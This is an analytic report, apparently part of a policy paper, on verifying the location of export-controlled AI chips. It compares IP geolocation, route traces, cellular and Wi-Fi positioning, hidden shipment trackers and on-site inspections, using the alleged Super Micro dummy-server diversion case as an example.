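Even a perfectly accurate database would not necessarily show where a chip is. Iyengar and colleagues list four things that the location of an address can mean: where the user is, where traffic leaves a network, where the network's equipment is, or which country's rules apply to it. Geofeeds do not specify which one they report. Some privacy services publish their users' approximate locations instead of their servers' locations, so that websites show the right language and local results.

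In an AI cluster, most servers have private addresses that work only inside the data center. When a server connects to a machine outside, a gateway replaces the private address with its own public one, so the receiver may see a single address for thousands of chips. The gateway is usually in the same building as the servers, but internet protocols don't require this.

Several ordinary arrangements put the two far apart:

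- A proxy is a server that passes on requests under its own address.
- A virtual private network (VPN) carries traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere, and the traffic enters the public internet there. Companies use VPNs to connect their offices, and individuals use them for privacy.
- Cloud companies can move blocks of addresses between regions, and they can announce one address from many cities at once. Marques and Gasser excluded such addresses from their test because no single location could be right.

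A cluster with no internet connection has no public IP address to look up. Some operators isolate their machines this way for security. Latency measurement also fails on these clusters, and O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question how a ping-based scheme could work under such isolation.

A commercial VPN server can be far from its declared location. Dowling and colleagues tested 20 VPN services and found that 17 had traffic leaving from a different country than advertised. Two services offered servers in Mogadishu, Somalia, but one server replied to a measuring point in Nice in 0.33 ms and the other replied to one in London in 0.37 ms, so they were in France and Britain. Widely used location databases put roughly 8,000 of about 150,000 VPN addresses in the wrong country, largely because they had copied the locations the VPN companies declared.

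Better measurements can correct these errors, because the database has the wrong location for the VPN server. But they locate only the server, so they don't help find a customer who connects to it from another country.

Falsifying an IP-based location requires no special hardware. The services that do it are legal, cheap and in everyday business use, whereas fooling a satellite receiver takes at least a radio transmitter. The workshop participants concluded that organizations cannot rely on IP geolocation for security, although some do. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* likewise advises that IP databases alone are not designed to give the assurance export compliance needs. GeoComply offers a timing-based location service instead, so the advice also helps its sales.

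Many database companies also label addresses that belong to known VPNs and proxies. Such a label on a supposed data-center connection would be a good reason to question the owner. But honest companies also route traffic through central gateways, and a private gateway that serves a single customer may not appear on any list.

### Route traces, DNS and provider records

A verifier can also gather evidence about the connection with traceroute, a tool that lists the routers between two machines. Every packet carries a counter that each router reduces by one. The router that brings it to zero discards the packet and returns an error message with its own address. The verifier sends packets with counters of 1, 2, 3 and so on to get each router's address and response time.

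If a trace from Singapore enters a Malaysian provider's network and reaches the cluster's address after 6 ms, the result is consistent with a gateway in Malaysia. If the trace passes through Hong Kong first, it may have taken an indirect route to Malaysia, or the gateway may be in another country. Either trace normally ends at the gateway. A tunnel that starts there can appear as a single step or not at all, even if it crosses the South China Sea.

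The verifier also has to locate the routers on the list, which is difficult. In *Overconfident Coordinates* (2026), three commercial databases had a location for more than 92 percent of 52,784 router and destination addresses on traced routes, but MaxMind had one for only 46 percent. The paper also used geofeeds and hostnames to fill in missing context.

The Domain Name System (DNS) can translate an IP address back into a hostname, but the organization that controls the address block also controls that name. If a cluster's owner leases a block and publishes both its geofeed and its hostnames, agreement between the two is no better evidence than a single statement by the owner. A geolocation database that draws on both may just repeat the same location.

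Internet providers' records are more independent. A provider knows which building its line runs to, who pays for it and how much capacity the customer ordered. If a company claims to run 1,000 AI chips in Johor but the provider's line goes to a small office in Kuala Lumpur, an investigator has reason to question the claim. But the provider that serves the gateway may have no record of a private line another company runs from there to China. Providers may also refuse to share customer records with a foreign government, or help the customer deceive it.

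O'Gara and colleagues discuss these sources as additions to timing. Traces and DNS records can help show whether a packet's path is consistent with the distance that the response time suggests. Providers could describe how their networks connect, and chip owners could report which provider they use, so that the verifier can compare the two. O'Gara and colleagues consider such checks "not sufficient on their own" but say they can raise confidence in an estimate. IAPS proposes using them when a timing result looks suspicious, before the government opens a formal investigation.

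This is a sensible role, because a slow response could mean that the chip has been moved or that its packets took an indirect route. If a trace showed packets from Kuala Lumpur travelling through Tokyo, the detour would explain the delay without any smuggling.

### A cluster with a Malaysian address

In the earlier example, a Malaysian company has a license for 1,000 chips. Its servers contact an American software service every day, and the service records their public IP address. The address belongs to a Malaysian provider, and all the databases list it in Kuala Lumpur. The table shows how this result affects the case for various explanations.

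| Possible situation | Effect of the lookup |
|---|---|
| The chips are in the licensed data center | Consistent with it, but no proof |
| They are in another building in Malaysia | Left open, because city-level results are unreliable |
| They are in Shenzhen and use a Chinese provider's address | Excluded, unless the database is wrong |
| They are in Shenzhen, but their traffic leaves through Malaysia | Left open |
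| The gateway itself is outside Malaysia and the database is wrong | Left open by records alone; fast replies to pings from nearby can exclude it |
| They are offline in Shenzhen, and another machine reports their serial numbers | Left open, unless each chip must sign a fresh message |
| They are in the licensed data center, but a forbidden customer rents them | Left open |

A signed ping would add the most information in the fourth row. The gateway in Kuala Lumpur could answer an ordinary ping from Singapore within a few milliseconds, but a chip in Shenzhen could not return a signed answer that fast, however the operator routed it. Neither method can show whether the chip is in the right building.

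The result also depends on how many smugglers try to hide their location. Suppose 100 clusters have licenses for Malaysia, but ten of them are really in China, and five of those ten make no effort to hide it. If the database places these five correctly, it raises five justified alarms and misses the other five.

The number of false alarms depends on the database's accuracy. If it gets the country right for 96 percent of addresses, as IPinfo's did in the looking-glass test, about 4 of the 90 honest clusters will appear to be outside Malaysia. At MaxMind's 59 percent accuracy, about 37 will. These rates come from servers around the world, so they are only a rough guide to Malaysia. With the better database, 91 clusters pass the check, and 5 of them (5.5 percent) are in China, compared with 10 percent before the check.

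BIS could avoid many of the false alarms by checking only whether the address is in China, instead of whether it is in Malaysia. A cluster that is in Malaysia but that a database mistakenly lists in Singapore would then pass. BIS could also watch for changes of network. If a cluster has used the same Malaysian provider for a year and then appears under a different network, it is worth asking the company why, even if the database places both addresses in Kuala Lumpur. Many of these changes would be innocent, because companies do switch providers.

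### Catching careless smugglers

Looking up an IP address's location costs almost nothing, because MaxMind and DB-IP offer free versions of their databases and servers routinely record the addresses of machines that contact them. Chips need no new component, so the method can cover those already sold, provided that their servers contact a company willing to share its records. Some of this contact already exists. For example, Nvidia offers customers an optional location-monitoring service, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

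The record must also identify the chip. If ordinary server software reports the serial number, the owner can alter the report. A message signed with the chip's identity key would be better evidence that the chip was connecting through that address at that moment, but it would not show how far the chip was from the device using the address.

IAPS considers topology-based methods probably adequate for owners who greatly fear being caught, and inadequate for those with a moderate or strong incentive to cheat. This seems right for IP lookups, though they can still catch users who make mistakes. Smuggled chips often pass through several hands, and the final user in China may not know that anyone is checking the address, or may forget to hide it on one server out of hundreds. A single connection from a Chinese address can then reveal an otherwise hidden cluster.

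Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be useful even if smugglers can evade it, as long as it makes evasion more costly. An IP lookup adds practically no cost for a smuggler who already uses a VPN. However, a regulator could run one daily on every chip that connects, and use signed pings or inspections for chips whose results look wrong. The records can also help later investigations. If investigators learn in June that a company was a front, they can search the logs for its chips' last Malaysian address, the date it disappeared and the provider that served it.

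## Can cell towers or Wi-Fi networks locate a chip?

An IP address can belong to a gateway thousands of kilometers from the chip. Cell towers and Wi-Fi access points can locate a device more precisely because their signals fade quickly with distance. A phone usually connects to a tower within a few kilometers, and a laptop can detect an access point only within about 100 m. Phones use both to find their position indoors, where satellite signals are weak. The same methods could locate an AI server to within a few hundred meters in most cities, but AI servers seldom have a radio.

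### How a mobile network locates a device

The simplest clue to a device's location is its serving cell, the one it is connected to. A tower usually divides its surroundings into three 120-degree sectors, each with its own antenna and identity number. The network needs a phone's sector to deliver calls and data, so this information exists for every connected device.

Signal strength gives a rough idea of distance. The received power P falls with the distance d approximately as

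P ∝ 1/dⁿ,

where n is 2 in empty space and often 3 to 4 in built-up areas. The estimate is poor if something other than distance weakens the signal. If n is 3.5 and a metal rack blocks 99 percent of the power, the device inside appears almost four times as far away as it is.

Timing advance is more useful for a shielded server. Phones on the same tower transmit in assigned time slots, and a signal from a distant phone would arrive late and run into the next slot. The tower therefore tells that phone to transmit earlier, by an amount equal to the signal's round-trip time. In 4G networks the correction comes in steps of about 0.52 microseconds. At 300 m per microsecond, and with half of the time for each direction, one step corresponds to

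300 × 0.52 / 2 = 78 m.

The tower in effect pings the phone by radio, which avoids internet detours. But engineers designed the timing correction to keep transmissions from overlapping, and it includes no signed challenge to stop a dishonest device from influencing the result.

The table shows how much timing advance helps for a device at the outer edge of a 120-degree sector, if there are no reflections.

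| Information | City cell, 500 m radius | Rural cell, 10 km radius |
|---|---|---|
| Serving cell alone | 0.26 km² | 105 km² |
| Serving cell and timing advance | 0.08 km², along an arc 1 km long | 1.6 km², along an arc 21 km long |

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Verified NTN Positioning for 6G*, call this combination robust but coarse. Even the rural result would distinguish Gdansk from Kaliningrad, 100 km away, while timing over the internet may not.

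5G networks can locate a device more accurately by measuring round-trip times to several towers, differences in arrival time, or the angle at which a signal arrives. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) gives the targets in Release 16 of the mobile standards. For commercial uses, the error should be under 10 m outdoors and 3 m indoors at least 80 percent of the time. For regulatory uses, it should be under 50 m. Meeting these targets requires several well-placed towers within range, which rural sites often lack.

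Measured results for a server in a rack are hard to find. *The Vienna 4G/5G Drive-Test Dataset* (2026) reports that timing-advance methods located 4G base stations with an error of about 39 m, using phone measurements taken at many known positions around each station. Locating a server from base stations is the opposite task. The server stays in one place and may receive signals from only one or two towers, so the error would probably be larger.

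The operator must also have kept the right records. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) simulates Allentown, Pennsylvania, to test language models on surveillance tasks, and it models what a carrier stores. Its call and text records contain only the serving cell, while the timing advance is in a separate log of network events. A verifier that received only the call and text records would be limited to the first row of the table.

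### Access points as landmarks

A Wi-Fi access point regularly broadcasts an identifier, called a BSSID, so that devices can find it. *Your Signal, Their Data* (2025) notes that access points rarely move after installation, so a database of their positions can serve as a map. *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* (Rye and Levin, 2024) describes how Apple and Google build such databases. Phones that have determined their own position, usually from satellites, report it along with the access points they detect. Other devices can then send a list of nearby access points to the service. Google's service returns the device's position, while Apple's returns the positions of the access points so that the device can calculate its own.

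Wi-Fi location databases that phones keep updating seem to stay current, although Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys objected in Semiconductor Engineering that Google's map of Wi-Fi hotspots is several years old and obsolete. In Rye and Levin's laboratory test, a new access point took about a week to appear in Apple's database, and one they had switched off took about as long to disappear. Of 10 million access points they followed for a month, only 0.06 percent moved more than 1 km.

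Rye and Levin report that Apple's system has a precision on the order of meters. They also checked it for about 60,000 access points listed in WiGLE, a separate database that volunteers maintain. Apple had positions for 90 percent of them, and 98 percent of those positions were within 1 km of WiGLE's, which is more than close enough to identify a country.

In the countryside, the main problem is coverage. One mapped access point at a farmhouse is enough to place a nearby device within about 100 m, but a device that detects no mapped access point gets no position. Coverage largely follows population, except in mainland China, where Rye and Levin found only thousands of the roughly 490 million access points they found worldwide. They suspect that Chinese restrictions on geographic data are the reason, and that more may be visible from inside the country. A chip in Shenzhen might therefore get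 no result even if it accurately reported its surroundings, and so might a chip at a remote site in Malaysia.

### When the device reports what it hears

In one arrangement, the server lists the cells or access points it detects, and the verifier looks them up. The lookup may be accurate, but the suspected company controls the machine that produces the list. Rye and Levin point out that the Apple and Google databases do not require proof that a device can detect the access points it names. The identifiers are also public, so knowing them does not prove that the server is nearby. As with satellite coordinates, the chip's signature would not prove that the list is true.

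An attacker can also fake these signals. Researchers showed in 2009 that imitation access points could make Apple devices calculate a position in a distant city, and later work extended this to Google's and Microsoft's location services. IAPS cites a demonstration from August 2013 that cost less than $120. At the DEF CON security conference in 2010, a researcher imitated a cell tower with about $1,500 of equipment, and phones in the room connected to it. That demonstration used second-generation technology, in which the phone does not check the network's identity. Newer networks prove their identity to the phone, but a device can detect and report a cell without completing that check.

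These costs are trivial compared with the price of a single AI server. Tavenner reports that CSET also found that methods based on surrounding networks are not secure enough.

### When the mobile operator does the measuring

The operator can instead calculate the position from measurements at its own towers. This does not rely on a location reported by the device, so the owner cannot change the result by editing a report. The operator also knows which subscription it is measuring, because the SIM card proves its identity with a secret key. To deceive an honest operator, a smuggler generally has to leave a radio with that SIM card in the approved place.

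Mobile operators already sell this kind of check, mainly to prevent fraud. Many use a common interface from CAMARA, an open-source project that the operators' association GSMA supports. According to Telefónica's *Device Location Verification API*, a network has to track devices anyway to serve them. A customer sends the center and radius of a circle, and the operator reports whether the device is inside. Orange's *Device Location Verification* likewise compares the circle with the position the operator has detected.

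GSMA's *Banco Dayvcoval Case Study* (2025) describes a Brazilian bank that uses the service through the operators Vivo, Claro and TIM. When people apply for an account or a loan, the bank asks for permission to check their location, then compares it with their home address. An export license could require a chip owner to give the same permission.

A location check can only be as precise as the network's own estimate. Vonage's *Device Location Verification API* returns TRUE if the network's estimated area lies entirely within the requested circle. If the estimate is a 21 km arc, a circle with a 2 km radius cannot contain it, so a rural data center that reported its true location could not get TRUE. API Evangelist's *GSMA Camara Project Device Location Verification API* lists a permitted accuracy range of 2 to 200 km. Nokia's *Location verification* accepts a radius in meters, but some networks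 may not be that precise.

API Evangelist describes a comparison with the device's last known location, which could be out of date if the device has been off. Nokia's version lets the customer set a maximum age for that location. A verifier would need such a limit to establish that the device is there now.

Mobile standards bodies are also developing a stronger check for phones that connect directly to satellites. A satellite's beam can cover parts of several countries, so the serving cell may not reveal which country the phone is in. The phone can report its satellite-navigation position, but that report may be false. With network-verified location, the network takes its own measurements and checks whether the report is consistent with them. Wang and colleagues list emergency calls, police wiretaps, public warnings and billing among the uses. They add that the network may need to confirm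 only that the device is inside an allowed country, without revealing its exact position.

Export enforcement needs almost exactly this kind of answer, but Wang and colleagues say that research on satellite-based positioning still consists mostly of visions and system-level studies, with few mature, tested systems. They also expect verification to require combining several kinds of measurement, because no single satellite or airborne platform provides enough independent measurements. The servers would still need a radio with a path to the sky.

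### Trusting the operator

Network-side positioning requires trusting the network operator instead of the chip's owner. A Malaysian operator has no obvious reason to help a shell company smuggle chips, and it would risk its own business by falsifying records. A bribed employee could still falsify them, however, and as with a signed geofeed, the operator's signature would not prove that the reported location was correct.

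A mobile operator's statement about where a chip is may not be independent evidence if the operator's government wants the chips to move, or if a future treaty requires that government to prove where its chips are. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are all state-owned, so a statement from one of them would amount to a statement by the Chinese state. In the United Arab Emirates, one of the countries through which smugglers have sent chips to China, a federal investment fund owns most of the operator e&. Asking a second operator helps only if the same government cannot instruct both.

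In delay-based verification, the verifier can run its own landmark server, so it does not have to trust anyone in the chip's country. It can't do the same with cell towers, because it would need a radio license and a site within a few kilometers of each data center.

Even an honest mobile operator can locate only the SIM card and its radio, not the accelerator. Suppose the Malaysian company from the earlier example has 1,000 chips in 125 servers, and each server has a cellular modem. If the chips go to Shenzhen but the modems stay behind, the operator can truthfully confirm that all 125 modems are in Malaysia.

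Sending the chip a signed challenge through the modem would not reliably reveal that the two are far apart. A 4G round trip typically takes 30 to 50 ms, and the time varies, so the extra 26 ms or so to Shenzhen and back could go unnoticed. The 5G CATS design avoids this problem by putting the radio in the processor's package, but no current accelerator has such a radio.

The method would still catch some careless smugglers. If they take a server to China with its Malaysian SIM card still inside and the server connects to a network there, the Chinese operator has to ask the Malaysian operator to authenticate the card. The Malaysian operator then learns which country the card is in, without measuring any signals.

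IAPS describes a related system for stolen phones. Every phone has an identification number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a blocklist, which makes a stolen phone much less useful. But an AI chip can keep training models without mobile service.

### Putting radios in a data center

AI accelerators have no modem or antenna, and the servers that hold them normally communicate by cable, so chipmakers would typically have to add at least an antenna. IAPS also rejects short-range tags such as RFID and NFC, which have a range of only about 1 cm to 100 m and need readers already installed in the data center.

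Metal racks and building walls block radio signals, but this is less of a problem for cellular than for satellite navigation. A usable cellular signal often has a power of 10⁻¹³ watts or more, about 1,000 times that of GPS at ground level. If the signal still cannot reach the server, the operator can run a cable to an antenna elsewhere in the building. The network then locates the antenna, which is again in a different place from the chip.

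Many data centers also restrict transmitters for security, because a modem inside a server opens a connection to the outside world that bypasses the firewall. Some operators accept one or two cellular modems per site so they can reach their equipment when the main network fails, but a modem in every server is a much larger risk. Customers abroad may also object. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over concerns that its chips might contain backdoors. Nvidia denied that they did, but a built-in radio would make such suspicions harder to dispel.

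Security staff are more likely to accept a Wi-Fi receiver that only listens for access points than a device that transmits. However, a receiver that only listens leaves the operator relying on the server's report of what it hears. The operator can measure a device's position independently, which is more trustworthy, only if the device transmits.

Large AI data centers are often built on large plots outside cities, where land and power are available. A Wi-Fi receiver there may detect only the company's own access points. Staff phones could add those access points to the public databases, but the company would then control both the server and the access points used to locate it.

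The hardware would be cheap. A basic 4G module sells for roughly $10 to $30 and a 5G module for roughly $50 to $200, which would add around 0.1 percent or less to the price of an AI server. With an antenna, cable and SIM card, the total would probably be $50 to $250 per server, or about $6,000 to $31,000 for the 125 servers in the example, plus perhaps a few dollars a month for each subscription. Deutsche Telekom's *Technical Details* notes that a device located by the network needs no separate GPS module or antenna.

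This estimate leaves out the costs of redesigning the server, getting the radio approved in each country and reviewing its security. Those costs could easily exceed the price of the modules, particularly for a server model that sells in small numbers. A modem would add only a few watts to the thousands an AI server already uses, so battery life and power consumption, which Borza also mentioned, should matter little here.

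### Trackers hidden in shipments

US authorities already use radio trackers on AI hardware, but they place them secretly in shipments. An August 2025 Reuters report, carried in Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), cites two people with direct knowledge of the practice, who said it covers only selected shipments under investigation. BIS is typically involved, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may take part.

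Five other people in the server trade knew of trackers in shipments containing Nvidia and AMD chips from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes, some about the size of a smartphone, and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and even in the servers. Dell said it knew of no government program to put trackers in its shipments. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it does not install secret tracking devices, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*.

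Reuters did not say which technology the trackers use or what data they record. Commercial shipment trackers usually record times and positions. They get positions from satellites when they can and otherwise from cell towers or Wi-Fi, and they send the record over a mobile network. Some also have light or shock sensors, which can show when someone opened or dropped the box. A government tracker probably records at least times and positions, since investigators want to know where the shipment went.

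Trackers were used on export-controlled shipments as early as 1985, when the US Customs Service intercepted a crate of equipment from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and installed one under a search warrant. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) calls their use in chip shipments relatively new. Reason says that tracking a private company's shipments requires a warrant or the company's consent, citing a 2012 Supreme Court decision about a GPS device. Reuters's source said that agents sometimes install trackers with only administrative approval, but that a warrant makes the data easier to use as evidence in a criminal case.

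Encryption and signatures can protect a tracker's reports from forgery, but anyone who finds the tracker can remove it from the goods. Its reports of its own position will still be correct but will no longer show where the chips are. The tracker therefore relies on the smuggler not knowing where it is, or whether there is one.

That protection has already weakened. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly search diverted servers for trackers. An affidavit in a US criminal case from August 2025 quotes a message telling a defendant to look carefully for a tracker on servers with Nvidia H200 chips.

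Trackers can still be worthwhile if smugglers miss some of them. Suppose the authorities put trackers in 10 percent of a smuggler's shipments, and the smuggler finds 70 percent of the trackers. Each shipment has a 3 percent chance of carrying an undiscovered tracker. Over 20 shipments, the chance of at least one undiscovered tracker is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 percent. The smuggler also has to search all 20 shipments, even though only about two contain trackers.

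The main advantage of trackers is that they work before anyone switches on the chips. An accelerator in a crate has no power or network connection, so it cannot respond to a ping. Avellar and Grunewald therefore say that delay-based verification offers limited visibility during shipping and warehousing. A tracker has its own battery and radio, so it can report a box's location while the box is moving from a Malaysian warehouse to China.

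Tracking chips before they are installed is valuable because a shell company may never install the chips it imports. A ping-based system would detect only that the chips had missed their reporting deadline, and the company might have vanished by then. Pings become more useful than trackers once a data center has unpacked its servers. A tracker in the packaging is thrown away, and one inside a server eventually runs out of battery, while the chips can begin to answer pings.

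## What can an on-site inspection establish?

An inspector can look at the chip itself, whereas radio methods locate an antenna or a SIM card. The chip doesn't need power or a network connection, so an inspector can also check servers stored in a warehouse or a cluster kept offline for security. But a visit covers only one day, and its value depends on whether the inspector can tell a genuine chip from a fake.

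### From paperwork to report

Avellar and Grunewald divide an inspection into four steps. BIS could carry out these steps itself or assign them to private auditors, but it does not yet have a system for accrediting auditors.

1. Before the visit, the company submits its export license, its statement of who will use the chips and for what, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and shipping and receiving logs. It also names everyone who will accompany the inspectors and supplies their credentials.
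2. On site, the inspectors compare the number of chips with the number reported to BIS. They physically check the serial numbers of a random sample and go through the company's equipment records.
3. They photograph the equipment they have checked, with the time and place embedded in each picture, and save screenshots of the matching inventory records.
4. They write a report that lists the serial numbers they verified, any discrepancies, the company's explanations and recommended follow-up. BIS can use it to plan the next visit or to decide whether to renew the license.

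An on-site inspection gives strong evidence of where an accelerator is, because the inspectors travelled there themselves and don't have to trust a receiver or a database. It gives weaker evidence of which accelerator it is, because inspectors identify it by a serial number that may be only on a sticker.

### A record of what should be there

An inspector who counts 9,500 chips learns little without knowing that the site should have 10,000. BIS already holds license applications and export filings, which state quantities and end users. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records show cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today. A company that received 10,000 chips over three years and legally resold 2,000 would appear to be 2,000 short.

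BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs. The exception is the Data Center Validated End User program, under which BIS approves data-center companies in advance to receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. These companies must keep logs and report twice a year, and BIS could extend the requirement to others.

License records may soon cover more chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the U.S. Commerce Department announced new license requirements on November 16 for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. In an earlier smuggling case, prosecutors said shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore had not needed a license at the time.

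An inspector who knows only roughly how many chips a site should hold can still detect a large diversion. AI servers typically hold eight chips and draw about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 chips need 1,250 servers and about 12.5 megawatts, before cooling. If the declared site is an office with an ordinary power connection, the inspector can tell that something is wrong without checking serial numbers.

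### How many chips to check

If it takes ten minutes to slide out a server, open it and read the numbers inside, one inspector would need about 208 hours to check all 1,250 servers, but much less time to check a random sample.

Let f be the share of chips that are missing. A chip picked at random from the record is present with probability 1 − f. If the inspector picks n chips, the chance that all of them are present is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one gap is about

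P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 chips are missing, so the missing fraction f is 0.05. With 59 random checks, the probability P of detecting at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95 percent. If only 100 are missing, f is 0.01, and the inspector needs 299 checks for the same probability. For small f, a 95 percent chance of detection takes about 3/f checks.

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
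|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 |
| 500 | 59 |
| 100 | 299 |
| 10 | 2,995 |

The formula assumes the inspector might check the same chip twice. A real inspector would not, and so needs slightly fewer checks, 294 instead of 299 if 100 chips are missing and about 2,600 instead of 2,995 if ten are. For a given share of missing chips, the size of the data center hardly matters. If 5 percent are missing, about 59 checks are enough whether the record lists 10,000 chips or 100,000.

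Sampling is therefore better at detecting bulk smuggling than small diversions. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips had entered China. An inspector who asked to see four of those 130 servers, chosen at random, after the alleged diversion would have had about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

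The inspector also has to spread the checks over many servers, because smugglers usually move whole servers. If 5 percent of the chips are missing and they left in complete servers, reading all eight chips in each of eight servers gives 64 serial numbers but only eight independent checks. The chance of finding a gap is then 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent. Reading one chip in each of 59 servers would be a much better sample, and at ten minutes per server it would take about ten hours.

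### What the sampling rule assumes

The formula holds only if the sample is random. If the company's staff lead the inspectors to the racks they prefer, 59 checks may provide no more evidence than one. BIS can draw the sample from its own record and reveal the serial numbers only when the inspectors arrive. If the company refuses access to a server, for example because a customer's confidential work is running on it, the inspectors should count that server as unverified rather than replace it with another.

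The rule also assumes that a chip with the right label is the right chip. Suppose smugglers have replaced every missing chip with a fake, and an inspector who examines a fake recognizes it with probability q. The chance of detecting the fraud becomes

P = 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ.

If 5 percent of the accelerators are fake and an inspector recognizes half of the fakes they check, they need to check 119 randomly chosen accelerators to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake. If they recognized every fake, they would need to check 59. An inspector who reads only the labels won't find any fakes if the labels are good copies, however many accelerators they check.

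Finally, the chips must not be moved between sites during the inspection. A company with two licensed sites but enough chips for only one could relabel the chips overnight and drive them to the second site. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting both sites on the same day or by putting tamper-evident seals on the servers at the first site.

A missing chip may have been replaced because it broke, so its absence does not prove smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year without any smuggling. An inspector who checked 300 of those chips at random against a year-old list would have about a 74 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch. The inspector would then need either repair records that explain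 the mismatches or a rule that allows a few.

### The dummy servers

A US criminal case involves false labels. The indictment, unsealed in March 2026, charges three men affiliated with the server manufacturer Super Micro: co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a fixer.

The Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. About $510 million of servers allegedly went there in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

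Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious as the orders grew. It put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with the buyer's executives to control access during audits, and helped produce false leases suggesting the buyer had enough data-center space.

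In August 2025, the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say that the auditors saw dummies, non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers, and that the real ones had already gone to China. The Justice Department says there were thousands of dummies in total.

Four months later, Commerce arranged its own inspection. A surveillance recording from December 18 allegedly shows Sun and a broker preparing some of the same dummies in a rented warehouse. They used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach others, then packed the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. Sun also allegedly answered the Commerce officer's questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

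Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice among the four counts. The plea agreement requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask, and Sun's sentencing is set for September 8, 2027. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw is due in court on May 3, 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

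These remain allegations against Liaw and Chang. It is unclear whether the Commerce officer believed the display, since the Justice Department describes it only as an attempt to pass the inspection. The August audit is more worrying because the auditors worked for the company that built the servers and still recorded more than 2,000 of them.

In this case, the formula's f is close to 1 and its q is close to 0. A reliable test of a few servers would have helped, but counting more boxes would not. If half of the 2,107 had been dummies, testing five at random would have exposed the fraud with a probability of 97 percent, and one test would have been enough if all of them had been dummies.

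A warehouse full of servers still in their boxes months after delivery was also a warning sign, and spotting it required no test. Servers with AI chips lose value quickly as newer models appear, so a company that buys thousands of them normally puts them to use. Leaving them boxed for months needs an explanation even if every label is correct.

### Matching the safeguard to the trick

Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should check the hosts' credentials against the list submitted in advance, look for signs of tampering on labels, and physically test whether equipment works. They also suggest reading serial numbers as a first screen and then having a powered-on chip sign a message with its identity key.

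| Trick | Safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or non-working replicas | Open the server, switch it on and run a demanding task | A working server with other chips may pass |
| Copied or transferred labels | Get a signed response from the chip | The response may come from a chip elsewhere |
| Impostors among the hosts | Check credentials submitted in advance | A real employee can also lie |
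| Chips borrowed for the visit | Give short notice | Replicas may already be on site |
| A cooperative auditor | Have BIS choose the auditor and change auditors between visits | Someone can bribe the new one |

If the inspector sends a chip a challenge to sign over the data center's own network, a server in Malaysia could relay it to the real chip in Shenzhen and return that chip's signature. To prevent this, the inspector can unplug the server from every network, check it for hidden radios and connect a trusted laptop directly, so that a correct signature has to come from something inside the server.

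A visit that includes this test establishes the chip's identity, place and time together, as a signed ping does, but it also ties the chip to a single server. A smuggler could defeat the test only by extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in another device.

Boxed servers are inconvenient to test because a warehouse may not have the power supply to run even one. Staff would have to take the chosen servers to a data center or a test bench, with the inspector watching throughout. But the inspector needs to test only a few servers to rule out wholesale substitution, and a sample of 59 or 299 is needed only to find smaller losses.

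### How many visits BIS can make

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 54 before export and 1,786 after shipment. The findings of a House bill, reproduced on Congress.wiki, list more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries for the year before. These totals cover all kinds of controlled goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts, so only some of the checks concern AI chips. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 17 for every check.

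Export control officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the checks, or around 1,600. BIS had only about a dozen of these officers in the mid-2020s, so each would have to complete more than 130 checks a year, often in several countries. A visit that takes ten hours of opening servers, plus travel, is hard to fit into that schedule.

GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but that it had no long-term workforce plan. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the bureau put its defense-related activities at $239 million, about twice the 2024 level, and promised more enforcement abroad. For fiscal year 2027, the administration has requested $450 million for the bureau as a whole. Avellar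 and Grunewald think that even this would not fully close the gap, so they want private auditors to do part of the work.

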